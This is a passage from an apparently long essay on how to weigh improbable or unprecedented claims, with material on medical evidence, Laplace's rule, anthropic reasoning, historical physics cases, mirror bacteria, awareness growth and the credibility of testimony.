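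According to chemistry, a solution's effects depend on what it contains, so a 30C remedy should act like plain water. Homeopaths have suggested that water keeps an imprint of the substances it once contained. But the bonds between water molecules rearrange within trillionths of a second, and manufacturers often drip the water onto sugar pills and let it evaporate. In a 2010 review of homeopathy, a British House of Commons committee called the imprint idea scientifically implausible and concluded from reviews of clinical trials that the remedies work no better than placebos.

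*Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position* connects this case to a wider dispute about evidence in medicine, because the more weight doctors give to reasoning about mechanisms, the more they can count homeopathy's implausibility against it. Yet a doctor who thinks mechanisms matter little still has good reason to reject a 30C remedy, because the claim that it works conflicts with chemistry. Some other homeopathic remedies do not raise this conflict, because they are only slightly diluted and contain enough of the original substance to have an effect, good or bad. Chemistry also does not rule out patients feeling better after a sympathetic consultation.

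### Do doctors need evidence of mechanisms?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that scientists need evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence of a correlation to establish that one thing causes another. They were disagreeing with supporters of evidence-based medicine, who rank randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment at random, far above reasoning from biology. A correlation alone may be spurious, as when regions with more storks have more births. Russo and Williamson also appealed to history. Doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented childbed fever, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and they fully accepted that smoking causes lung cancer only when they knew the mechanism.

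Howick draws the opposite conclusion from these cases, that well-controlled trials are often sufficient evidence without a known mechanism. Many mothers and babies died because doctors waited for an explanation of Semmelweis's results, and governments would have saved many lives by acting on the early smoking studies.

Howick tests this on a trial published in 2001 that seems to be a harder case. In 2000, researchers arranged prayers for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Those patients turned out to have had shorter stays (p = 0.01) and shorter fevers (p = 0.04). Howick says we can dismiss this result without discussing mechanisms, because the death rates were similar, the other differences were tiny, and the look-elsewhere effect could explain them if the researchers measured many outcomes.

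The criticisms of the trial are fair, but even a flawless trial would not have made the claim credible. Under standard statistical assumptions, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 28, which would raise a prior of one in a million to only about one in 36,000. The prior is so low because the prayers came years after the recoveries they supposedly caused, which conflicts with physics. Much weaker evidence can support deep brain stimulation, which also lacks a known mechanism but does not conflict with physics.

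Howick and Williamson may disagree less than it seems. In a reply that Howick prints, Williamson says that scientists need evidence that some linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial could itself supply, but don't necessarily need to know what the mechanism is. Howick objects that this is circular if the only evidence for the mechanism is the effect it is supposed to explain. On Williamson's view, the aspirin case is not a counterexample, because trials can show that aspirin works through some mechanism without identifying it.

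In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026), Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, including Williamson, defend the view that doctors should examine both kinds of study. They argue that trials and laboratory studies tend to have different biases, so each can check the other, much as ICARUS's separate clock was a check on OPERA's. They deny that studies of mechanisms are inherently poor evidence, since such studies range from animal experiments to randomised trials, and reviewers can assess each for bias. But they also quote the philosopher Alex Broadbent, who calls finding mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for inferring causes.

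Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a '+' to 'EBM' Is Insufficient and Misleading*, questions whether the two kinds of evidence are separate. Drawing on work by Phyllis Illari and Russo, she argues that researchers already rely on beliefs about mechanisms when they design a trial. In one famous trial, women took folic acid from before conception until the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent defects of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. The tube closes by about the 28th day, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so if the researchers had started treatment at the first antenatal visit, they would have found no benefit, however many women took part.

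Such a trial would be like a failed search with d equal to zero. Doctors could learn this only by knowing something about how embryos develop, so knowledge of mechanisms can be essential for interpreting a negative result. Greenhalgh's argument also limits what Jones and colleagues can claim for independent checks, because a mistaken belief about a mechanism could affect both the laboratory studies and the design of the trial. She admits that there is no agreed method for choosing between equally plausible-sounding accounts of a mechanism.

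### From a mechanism to an effect

People also make the converse mistake of believing in an effect because they can see how it might come about. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* distinguishes evidence of a mechanism from a story that is merely psychologically compelling. Even good evidence of a mechanism may not show that the effect occurs, because another process may cancel or reverse it.

Cardiologists once thought that extra heartbeats could lead to cardiac arrest, so they gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but randomised trials later showed that they also made patients much more likely to die. In *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman (2023) say the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

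As a hypothetical example, a cardiologist might have been 95% sure that the drugs suppressed extra beats, 60% sure that this would prevent cardiac arrests, and 70% sure that the drugs did no greater harm in some other way. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold, the probability that all three hold is their product, only about 40%. The laboratory evidence was strongest for the first step, and more evidence for that step would hardly have changed the result.

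Sung and Holman note that every side uses this case to support its own view. Howick blames incomplete knowledge of the mechanism. Supporters of mechanistic evidence reply that doctors paid too little attention to such evidence, since doctors had little reason to think that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths. Holman mainly blames the drug industry's influence.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for Russo and Williamson, because both kinds of evidence seemed to agree. Women who took oestrogen had less heart disease than women who did not, and researchers could explain this by its effects on blood fats, blood vessels and clotting. A large randomised trial published in 2002 then found that the therapy did more harm than good. Howick notes that in the earlier studies, women who took hormones were also less likely to be murdered. Hormones can hardly explain that, so the two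 groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers still think the therapy protects the hearts of women in their fifties, since many participants in the trial were older.

Sung and Holman wrote about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, before its outcome was known, to avoid judging the case with hindsight. The drug removes amyloid plaques from the brain, and many researchers believe these plaques help cause the disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials when an interim analysis suggested the drug would fail. Later analysis found a benefit at high doses in one trial and none in the other. An advisory committee recommended against approval, with no member voting for it, but in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug on the grounds that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients.

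Sung and Holman expected the drug would eventually have to be withdrawn. Biogen did abandon it, but without completing the further trial the regulator had required, so the case never provided a clear test. Andreoletti (2024), in *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation*, thinks arguments from such unresolved cases are seriously limited and would rather compare the real-world results of whole regulatory programmes.

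Sometimes, though, reasoning from a mechanism is enough without a trial of the final outcome. Howick's example is a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, that is large enough to press on the windpipe. Doctors had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and they needed only simple mechanics to infer that a patient with a less obstructed windpipe will breathe more easily. Researchers ran a trial anyway, in which the patients did breathe more easily, and Howick asks whether running it was ethical.

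## Lack of precedent

People also doubt a claim because nothing like it has ever happened. How much this should lower their credence depends mainly on how many chances the event has had. A new airliner model that hasn't crashed in 20 flights may still be quite dangerous, but one that hasn't crashed in 20 million flights is very safe.

Laplace's rule of succession puts numbers on this. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. For an event that has never happened, this is

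P(event on next trial | none in n trials) = 1/(n + 2)

For the two airliners, the rule gives about 1 in 22 and 1 in 20 million. After 1,000 trials without the event, it gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p on every trial, that the trials are otherwise independent, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* illustrates the reasoning with billiard balls. Somebody rolls a ball at random along a table and marks where it stops. Each trial is another roll, and the event happens if the ball stops to the left of the mark. If n balls have all stopped to the right, the event will happen on the next roll only if that ball stops further left than all n + 1 earlier ones. Each of the n + 2 balls is equally likely to be the one furthest left, so the probability is 1/(n + 2).

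With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/2. This is the average of the values of p that the rule assumes are equally likely, and it reflects no evidence about the event. As Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains, people often describe the rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real count. Someone who instead added one success and 99 failures would start at 1 in 100. After 1,000 trials without the event, they would be at 1 in 1,100, close to Laplace's 1 in 1,002, despite starting fifty times lower.

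The starting value also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell 1992) gives Laplace's version for t possible outcomes, which assigns each outcome a probability of 1/t before any trials. Red gets 1/2 if we ask whether the first ball out of a bag will be red or not red, but 1/3 if we ask whether it will be red, blue or green.

The prior can still matter after 1,000 trials. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform prior treats a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. A uniform prior also assigns zero probability to the chance being exactly zero. As Earman points out, it therefore implies that an event that has never happened is certain to happen eventually if there are infinitely many trials. After 1,000 trials without the event,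 the probability that it will happen within the next 1,001 is one half.

Suppose instead that someone starts with a credence of one half that the event is impossible, and spreads the other half evenly over the values of p. After 1,000 trials without the event, they should give it a probability of about one in a million on the next trial, about a thousandth of what Laplace's rule gives. So someone with a good theoretical reason to think an event might be impossible should not use the rule unchanged.

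### Which trials count?

Laplace's rule does not specify what a trial is. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the answer can depend on whether we count in years or seconds. This makes the rule least reliable for new things, where people most want help. If an event has not happened in 50 years, the rule gives it a probability of about 2% in the coming year, whether we count in years or days. But if the event became possible only this morning, that probability is 50% when we count in years and 99.7% when we count in days.

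A trial without the event is also evidence against it only if the event could have happened in that trial. As with a failed search for a mechanism, each such trial multiplies the odds that the event has chance p, rather than being impossible, by 1 − p. If p is 1%, ten trials multiply the odds by 0.90 and a thousand multiply them by 0.00004. No nuclear reactor melted down before 1942, but none had been built, so those years leave the odds that a meltdown is possible unchanged.

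People also disagree about which past cases resemble the new one closely enough to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a company is about to launch a new type of rocket. Of 40 earlier first launches of new rockets, 16 failed (40%). Of the company's last 200 launches, all with older rockets, 2 failed (1%). The coming launch belongs both to the class of first launches and to the class of launches by this company.

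A narrower class, such as first launches by experienced companies, may contain only three launches. If all three succeeded, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of failure, which mostly reflects the prior. The narrowest class contains only the coming launch, and with no past launches to count, the rule gives 50%. An engineer could do better by asking why first launches fail. If they usually fail because of new engines, and this rocket uses the company's old engines, the 1% is more relevant than it first seemed.

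*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions hold within many overlapping groups. Nobody can check a prediction this way if the event will happen at most once, which is one reason people who compare superhuman AI with different past cases reach such different estimates.

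### Kinds nobody has seen

Sometimes the question is how likely we are to meet something of a new kind, whatever it turns out to be. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his statistical assistant I. J. Good published it as Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*. If we have made N observations, and n₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

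P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N

Zabell gives a sequence of ten observations that we can treat as a morning's birdwatching. The birdwatcher sees species 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1 and 2. Only species 3 and 6 appear once, so the estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet seen that morning is about 2/10, or 20%.

This works because two of the ten birds are the only ones of their species on the list, so each would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other nine. The next bird should also have about a two in ten chance of being new, as long as it is sampled from the same population in the same way. The estimate would be useless if the birdwatcher walked from a wood to a beach. For the same reason, European zoologists in 1799 could not have learned from the animals of Europe how many surprises to expect in Australia.

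Ohannessian (2010) explains that the method works particularly well when there are many rare kinds, as with the words of a language. It can be badly wrong when the sample is small. If the birdwatcher had seen five species twice each, the estimate would be zero, even though the wood could still hold other species.

Adding one to every count, as Laplace did, is a poor way to estimate the probability of something not yet seen. In an example from Sampson, a birdwatcher with a list of 30 species sees 1,000 birds but no nightingale. Adding one to each count gives nightingales a probability of 1 in 1,030, whatever the other counts were. Sampson calls this "a rotten way of approximating the true probabilities". The method also requires a complete list of species, which nobody has in an unexplored country.

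In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that doesn't need such a list. Zabell describes it using an urn that starts with only a black ball. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour. After ten draws there are eleven balls, one of them black, so the chance of a new colour is 1/11, or about 9%. Turing's method gives 20% for the same ten birds because it uses the number of species seen only once, which was two.

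Zabell asks how anyone could have credences about species they had never thought of. He answers that a person can have beliefs about how common the most common species is, how common the next is, and so on, without knowing what any of them are. He shows that a natural prior over such patterns leads to De Morgan's rule. But neither rule is much help with a particular new kind. All the unseen species share the birdwatcher's 20%, so a green bird with a forked tail that nobody has reported should get much less than that.

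### Disasters that leave no observers

If a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to find its traces, so our record of the past can never include one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of the risk of such disasters based on the geological record will therefore be too low.

Ćirković and colleagues consider a volcanic eruption so large that it has only a 10% chance of leaving survivors, and suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given period is one half. Of 200 planets like the Earth, 100 would have the eruption, and observers would remain on 10 of them. Observers would also remain on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or 1 in 11, would therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance of one half is 5.5 times as high. If a disaster leaves no survivors, every observer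 will find a record without one, so they conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on that record.

They recommend looking for evidence elsewhere. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and that count doesn't depend on which impacts our ancestors survived.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the record of past eruptions is a good guide to how likely they are. Survivors do tend to find fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

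We can check this with a case in which survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. We compare two possible chances of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11. Survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times more probable if the chance is 1 in 11. Given survival, finding one eruption is about 4 times more probable if the chance is 1 in 2. Together, survival and the record favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. We would get the same ratio if we compared these two chances of heads for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. Ćirković and colleagues assume a known chance of an eruption and work out what survivors will find, whereas a geologist knows the record and wants to work out the chance.

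Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on the eruptions. She has practically the same evidence about volcanoes as a human geologist, so it would be odd if they reached different conclusions. He admits that his argument depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when an event affects how many observers there will be. But anyone who rejects it would have to explain why the geologist should ignore evidence that the Martian may use.

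If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence that natural extinction risks are low. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of surviving this long would have been only about 1 in a million. Our survival is little evidence about dangers that people create, because nearly all those years passed before anyone could create them.

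### Predicting a first time

If an event has had no relevant trials, people have to assess it from theory. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Besides the lack of precedent, he had a good argument. Physicists could split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split nucleus released far more energy than the proton had carried. But in experiments only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Each proton carried roughly half a million electronvolts and each hit released roughly 17 million, so the apparatus used about three million times as much energy as it released.

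Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and looked for a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more, and nobody would have to keep firing particles at it. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains. Rutherford's calculation was correct for protons, but he had used it to draw a conclusion about every way of releasing the energy.

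Szilard did not know whether any element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934, but the elements he tested failed, and in December 1938 he suggested giving up the patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and in December 1942 he saw the first reactor start up in Chicago. A physicist in 1934 could reasonably have thought a chain reaction unlikely, since nobody had found an element that would sustain one, but had no reason to give it a tiny probability. In 1972, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained chain reactions about two billion years earlier, so the Chicago reactor was not the first after all.

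Theory can also count against an unprecedented event. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that the bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller from August 1946, set out the argument against this. By then there had been five nuclear explosions, so Laplace's rule would have given the next one a 1 in 7 chance of setting fire to the atmosphere. The physicists were much more confident that this wouldn't happen, because they had compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation.

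They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, even if nitrogen fused far more readily than they expected. The losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was that small only at temperatures well beyond what any bomb then planned could produce in a large volume of air. They also described another source of loss that would make the reaction even harder to sustain, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

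That caution looks sensible in light of Castle Bravo, the 1954 test in which a neglected lithium reaction raised the yield to 15 megatons, 2.5 times what the designers had thought most likely. They had a precedent in the large hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, which contains no lithium. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have wiped out a safety margin of 1.6. The atmosphere calculation was nevertheless more trustworthy than the Bravo forecast, because the physicists who made it deliberately chose assumptions that favoured ignition, whereas the bomb's designers were trying to make a best estimate.

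A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might miss it, and the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect it. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror life themselves. The group thought it was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make it unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

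Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the absence of past harm is not evidence that one would be safe. Nor is the fact that ordinary bacteria have not evolved into mirror ones over billions of years. A bacterium would have to reverse nearly all its molecules at once, so evolution could hardly have produced a mirror one in small steps, even if it would have flourished. We therefore have to judge the warning about mirror bacteria on its biology. One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, since most of the sugars and amino acids around it would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues reply that some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Researchers can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to them.

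In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that mirror bacteria were still a distant prospect and that restrictions should not stop work on mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which earlier steps to restrict, such as building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on global dangers and complained that the international community still had no plan for it.

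## New and detailed claims on which existing theory is silent

Biologists can assess the warning about mirror bacteria using what they know about immune systems and nutrients. Sometimes, though, accepted theory neither supports nor contradicts a claim, and there are no relevant past cases to count. The earlier table assumed a probability of 0.2 for such a claim, but someone assessing a real claim needs a basis for the probability they assign.

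### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose a doctor trying to explain a rash gives an infection a credence of 60% and an allergy 30%, and reserves 10% for causes she hasn't thought of. Philosophers call this last hypothesis the catch-all, meaning that the truth is something nobody has yet formulated. A colleague then suggests that a new hair dye might poison the skin directly. This was one of the unlisted causes, so its credence has to come out of the 10%. She might give it 4% and leave 6% for everything still unlisted.

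The hypothesis that the hair dye is the cause starts with a low credence because the doctor set aside only a small amount of credence for all the causes she hadn't considered, and the hair dye gets just a share of it. Being new doesn't lower its credence any further. If she had set aside none, the hypothesis would have started at zero.

To decide how much probability to reserve for the catch-all, the doctor could look back at 200 puzzling cases. If the true cause was missing from her first list in 20 of them, 10% would be reasonable. According to Steele and Stefánsson in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have proposed a model in which the catch-all's probability also depends on past experience of limited awareness. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make good sense of a catch-all, because it is supposed to cover everything outside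 the listed possibilities and nobody can survey everything. But they concede that people have credences in many claims whose meaning they can't state precisely, so the same doubt may wrongly count against those credences too. The doctor's 10% seems clear enough for practical purposes, though she will struggle to say how probable a particular symptom would be if the cause is something she has never imagined.

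Another danger is counting evidence twice. If she gives the hair dye a generous share of the reserve because it explains the rash so well, she can't then use the rash to raise its credence again. Price avoided this mistake in his example of a newcomer who sees the sun for the first time. Stigler explains that Price did not count the first sunrise as evidence that the sun keeps rising, because the newcomer could not have thought of the question before seeing it. Ten sunrises therefore count as nine returns. Under Price's assumptions, nine returns give odds of 1,023 to 1 that the chance of another return is better than even, whereas ten would give 2,047 to 1.

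### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for new possibilities that needs no catch-all. In ordinary Bayesian learning, people rule possibilities out and share the freed probability among the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø reverse this. When people become aware of a new possibility, they take probability from the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

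P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P⁺ is the credence afterwards. A doctor who had never reserved anything might have given the infection 2/3 and the allergy 1/3. If she now gives the hair dye 4%, the others fall to 64% and 32%, and the infection is still twice as probable as the allergy.

Reverse Bayesianism constrains how credence in the old hypotheses changes, but it does not determine the 4% given to the new one. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but reply that the usual Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's priors either.

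Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair, until another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. With invented numbers, you might have given 80% to an affair, 15% to their being warm friends and 5% to their being mere acquaintances. If you now give the party 50%, and think that only warm friends would plan one, the affair falls to 40% and warm friendship rises to 57.5%. The affair was more than five times as probable as warm friendship and is now less probable, which breaks the rule.

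A defender could adopt a weaker rule, which keeps your credences the same only on the assumption that one of the possibilities you had already considered is true. In the example, if you set the party aside, the affair is still more than five times as probable as the friendship. Steele and Stefánsson think this rule fails too, at least when a new idea divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose you are wondering whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language, and it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely, even though you haven't thought of another genre.

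Steele and Stefánsson consider the objection that you should have worked this out before. They reply that you couldn't have, because you lacked the idea that connected the owner's taste to the genre. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating two stages, revising what the person is aware of and then extending their beliefs. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

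Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay fixed when the new idea has no bearing on how the old hypotheses compare, which is probably true of the hair dye. But Perry's suggestion about the Earth's interior did affect how two old hypotheses compared. It made an age of billions of years more probable relative to Kelvin's 100 million for a reader who had never considered that the interior might flow.

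### Why silence does not mean fifty-fifty

Giving a probability of one half to every claim that nothing counts for or against leads to unjustified certainty. Suppose one explorer says that an undiscovered mammal lives in a certain forest, and another says that an undiscovered striped mammal lives there. If both claims get one half, anyone who learns that the first is true must become certain of the second, because the probability of an undiscovered striped mammal given an undiscovered mammal is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. By the same reasoning, they must also be certain that the forest contains undiscovered spotted and blue mammals.

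The principle of indifference is a more careful rule, under which people list the possibilities and give each the same credence if they have no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on the list, as it did for the red ball that got either 1/2 or 1/3. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example in which the list is a continuous range. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that the next cube's side will be at most 1 centimetre. If we spread our credence evenly over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2. It is 1/4 if we spread it over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimetres, and 1/8 if we spread it over the volume. If we know nothing else about the factory, we have no reason to prefer any of these answers.

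It is reasonable to give equal credence to each face of a die because we know that the faces are alike and that people throw dice in ways that favour none of them. Someone who has just heard a new claim usually has no comparable knowledge.

The logician William Stanley Jevons made a similar mistake in 1877 when he wrote that a person who sees a shark with a pilot fish for the first time should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Laplace's rule gives these odds after one success in one trial. John Venn, whom Stigler quotes, asked in reply whether the fish must again swim in front, at the same distance, in the same ocean and in the same season. Each extra requirement makes a repetition less likely, but the rule gives 2/3 however many we add.

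People who have no theory about a claim usually know something about related matters. If later explorers found an unknown mammal in one out of 50 similar forests, and one mammal species in 20 is striped, then the second explorer's claim should get a prior of roughly one in a thousand. Someone else might choose different forests for comparison and get one in 300, but both estimates are better than one half.

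### Simple but odd

Some Bayesians would also give simpler hypotheses higher priors. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise version of this idea. He imagined writing each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations it predicts. In its simplest form, a hypothesis whose shortest program has n binary digits gets a weight of

2⁻ⁿ

so each extra digit halves the weight. A program that is ten digits longer makes a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable beforehand.

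This formula doesn't measure how odd a hypothesis sounds. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it bizarre that the Sun should pull on the Earth across empty space, but his law of gravitation fits on one line. Earlier astronomers had described the planets' paths with combinations of circles, each with its own size and speed. That description was familiar but required far more numbers, so a simplicity prior would have favoured Newton's law.

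A short sentence can state a complex hypothesis. "A ghost moved the cup" is only five words, but a program that predicted when and how the ghost would move a cup might be enormous. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and no general method can find the shortest program for every hypothesis. Simplicity therefore gives at most a rough ranking of new claims, and a person who gives a claim low credence because it is strange can't appeal to simplicity without showing that the claim is also complicated.

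### Improbable guesses and improbable reports

A claim can also have a tiny prior merely because it is specific. Price used this point against Hume in 1767. He argued that the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet people believe the result on the word of an ordinary witness. He concluded that long odds against an event do not by themselves cancel out testimony for it. Hume replied in a letter, which Stigler quotes, that Price's treatment of the controversy was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", though he apparently never felt the need to retract his own argument.

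In *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief*, Mill objected to such arguments from Campbell and Bishop Butler. He said they confused improbability before the fact with improbability after it, or more exactly, the improbability that a mere guess is right with the improbability that an alleged fact is true. Before we hear the news, the odds against a man's having died yesterday may be ten thousand to one. But he had to die on some day, and every day was about as unlikely, so the odds give us no reason to doubt the report. The same is true of a lottery, where some ticket had to win, but not of a resurrection, because if the man stayed dead, nothing improbable happened. Price was therefore right about long odds, but a resurrection could still need much better testimony than a lottery result.

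Bayes' theorem shows when Mill's distinction matters. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 542,891 has won a lottery with a million tickets, and that the newspaper prints the wrong number 1% of the time. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. If the ticket won, the chance of this report is 0.99. If it lost, the chance depends on which numbers the newspaper prints when it makes a mistake:

| When the newspaper errs | Chance of this report if the ticket lost | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the ticket won |
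|---|---|---|---|
| It is equally likely to print any losing number | about 1 in 100 million | about 99 million | 99% |
| It prints 542,891 once in a thousand errors | 1 in 100,000 | 99,000 | about 9% |
| It always prints 542,891 | 1 in 100 | 99 | about 1 in 10,000 |

In the first row, a false report would have had to pick this number out of nearly a million others, which is just as improbable as the ticket's winning. The two improbabilities cancel, so the report is as likely to be true as the newspaper's reports usually are. In the last row they don't cancel, because over a million draws the ticket would win about once, but the newspaper would wrongly announce it as the winner about 10,000 times. This might happen if 542,891 were the number on the printer's sample page, or if the editor held that ticket and hoped to collect the prize.

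Laplace had made the same comparison with a witness who is right nine times out of ten. If the witness says that the ticket drawn from a box of 1,000 was number 79, the report is 90% credible. If the box holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says that the ball drawn was white, the report is less than 1% credible, because the witness calls a black ball white whenever he gets it wrong. Mill thought Laplace's witness was unrealistic. A messenger who misreports one number in ten might get a ball's colour wrong less than once in a thousand draws. If he got it wrong exactly once in a thousand, his report of a white ball would be 50% credible.

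Mill also imagined a regiment of 999 Englishmen and one Frenchman in which one man has been killed. If a witness says it was the Frenchman, we should believe him as readily as if he had named John Thompson, one of the Englishmen, because a mistaken witness could as easily have named any other man. Mill thought that in every case we should ask how probable the testimony would have been if the alleged fact were false.

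An event's oddity can be a legitimate reason to doubt a report of it. With two fair dice, ten double sixes in a row have a probability of about one in 3.7 million billion, the same as any other sequence of ten throws specified die by die. But people like to astonish, so a report of the double sixes is "more likely than the other to be made falsely" and is therefore less credible. Mill saw that oddity could also make a report more credible, since some witnesses check an extraordinary observation especially carefully before they report it.

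### How a report affects the witness

An improbable report can also change how far we trust the person who makes it. The philosopher Lydia McGrew (2025) finds in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility by reporting an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific, such as the winning number in a fair lottery. When a witness does lose credibility, the report can still substantially confirm the reported event, and agreement between independent witnesses can restore the lost credibility.

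A simple model with invented numbers illustrates these points. Suppose we are 90% sure that a witness is reliable, meaning that he always tells the truth. If he is unreliable, what he says is unrelated to the facts. If an unreliable witness picks lottery numbers at random, both kinds of witness are equally likely to name ticket 542,891 as the winner, so we remain 90% sure that he is reliable after he names it.

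Now suppose he says that he saw a wolf in a wood where we gave a wolf one chance in a thousand. A reliable witness would say this only if there was a wolf, while an unreliable one would say it one time in ten. Our trust in him falls from 90% to about 8%, but our credence in the wolf rises from 0.1% to about 8%. If a second witness of the same kind independently reports a wolf, our credence in the wolf rises to about 89%, and our trust in the first witness recovers to about 88%. A person who stopped listening after the first report would have discarded useful evidence.

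The philosopher Robert Fogelin described a man called Henry who tells a series of tall stories about meeting celebrities. Fogelin argued that the stories' low prior probabilities are enough to make Henry unbelievable. McGrew argues instead, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, that Henry is unbelievable because he tells several stories about events that would have had to happen independently, which is like one person winning several lotteries. If each meeting had a one in a thousand chance of happening, three meetings would have a one in a billion chance, while a man who makes up stories could easily tell three in an evening. So a single odd report should lower a witness's credibility much less than several unrelated ones.

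### Detailed scenarios

Detail costs more when nobody has observed what a claim describes. By the conjunction rule, two claims together can't be more probable than either alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose an engineer thinks a dam might fail within 50 years, and illustrates this with a story. A large flood comes (20%), debris blocks the spillway (10% if there is a flood), nobody clears it in time (50% if it is blocked), and the overflow washes the dam away (30% if nobody clears it). The whole story has a probability of 0.3%. Nobody has watched the dam fail, so the story is what Mill calls a guess, with no report to offset its low probability as the newspaper's report offset the odds against the lottery ticket.

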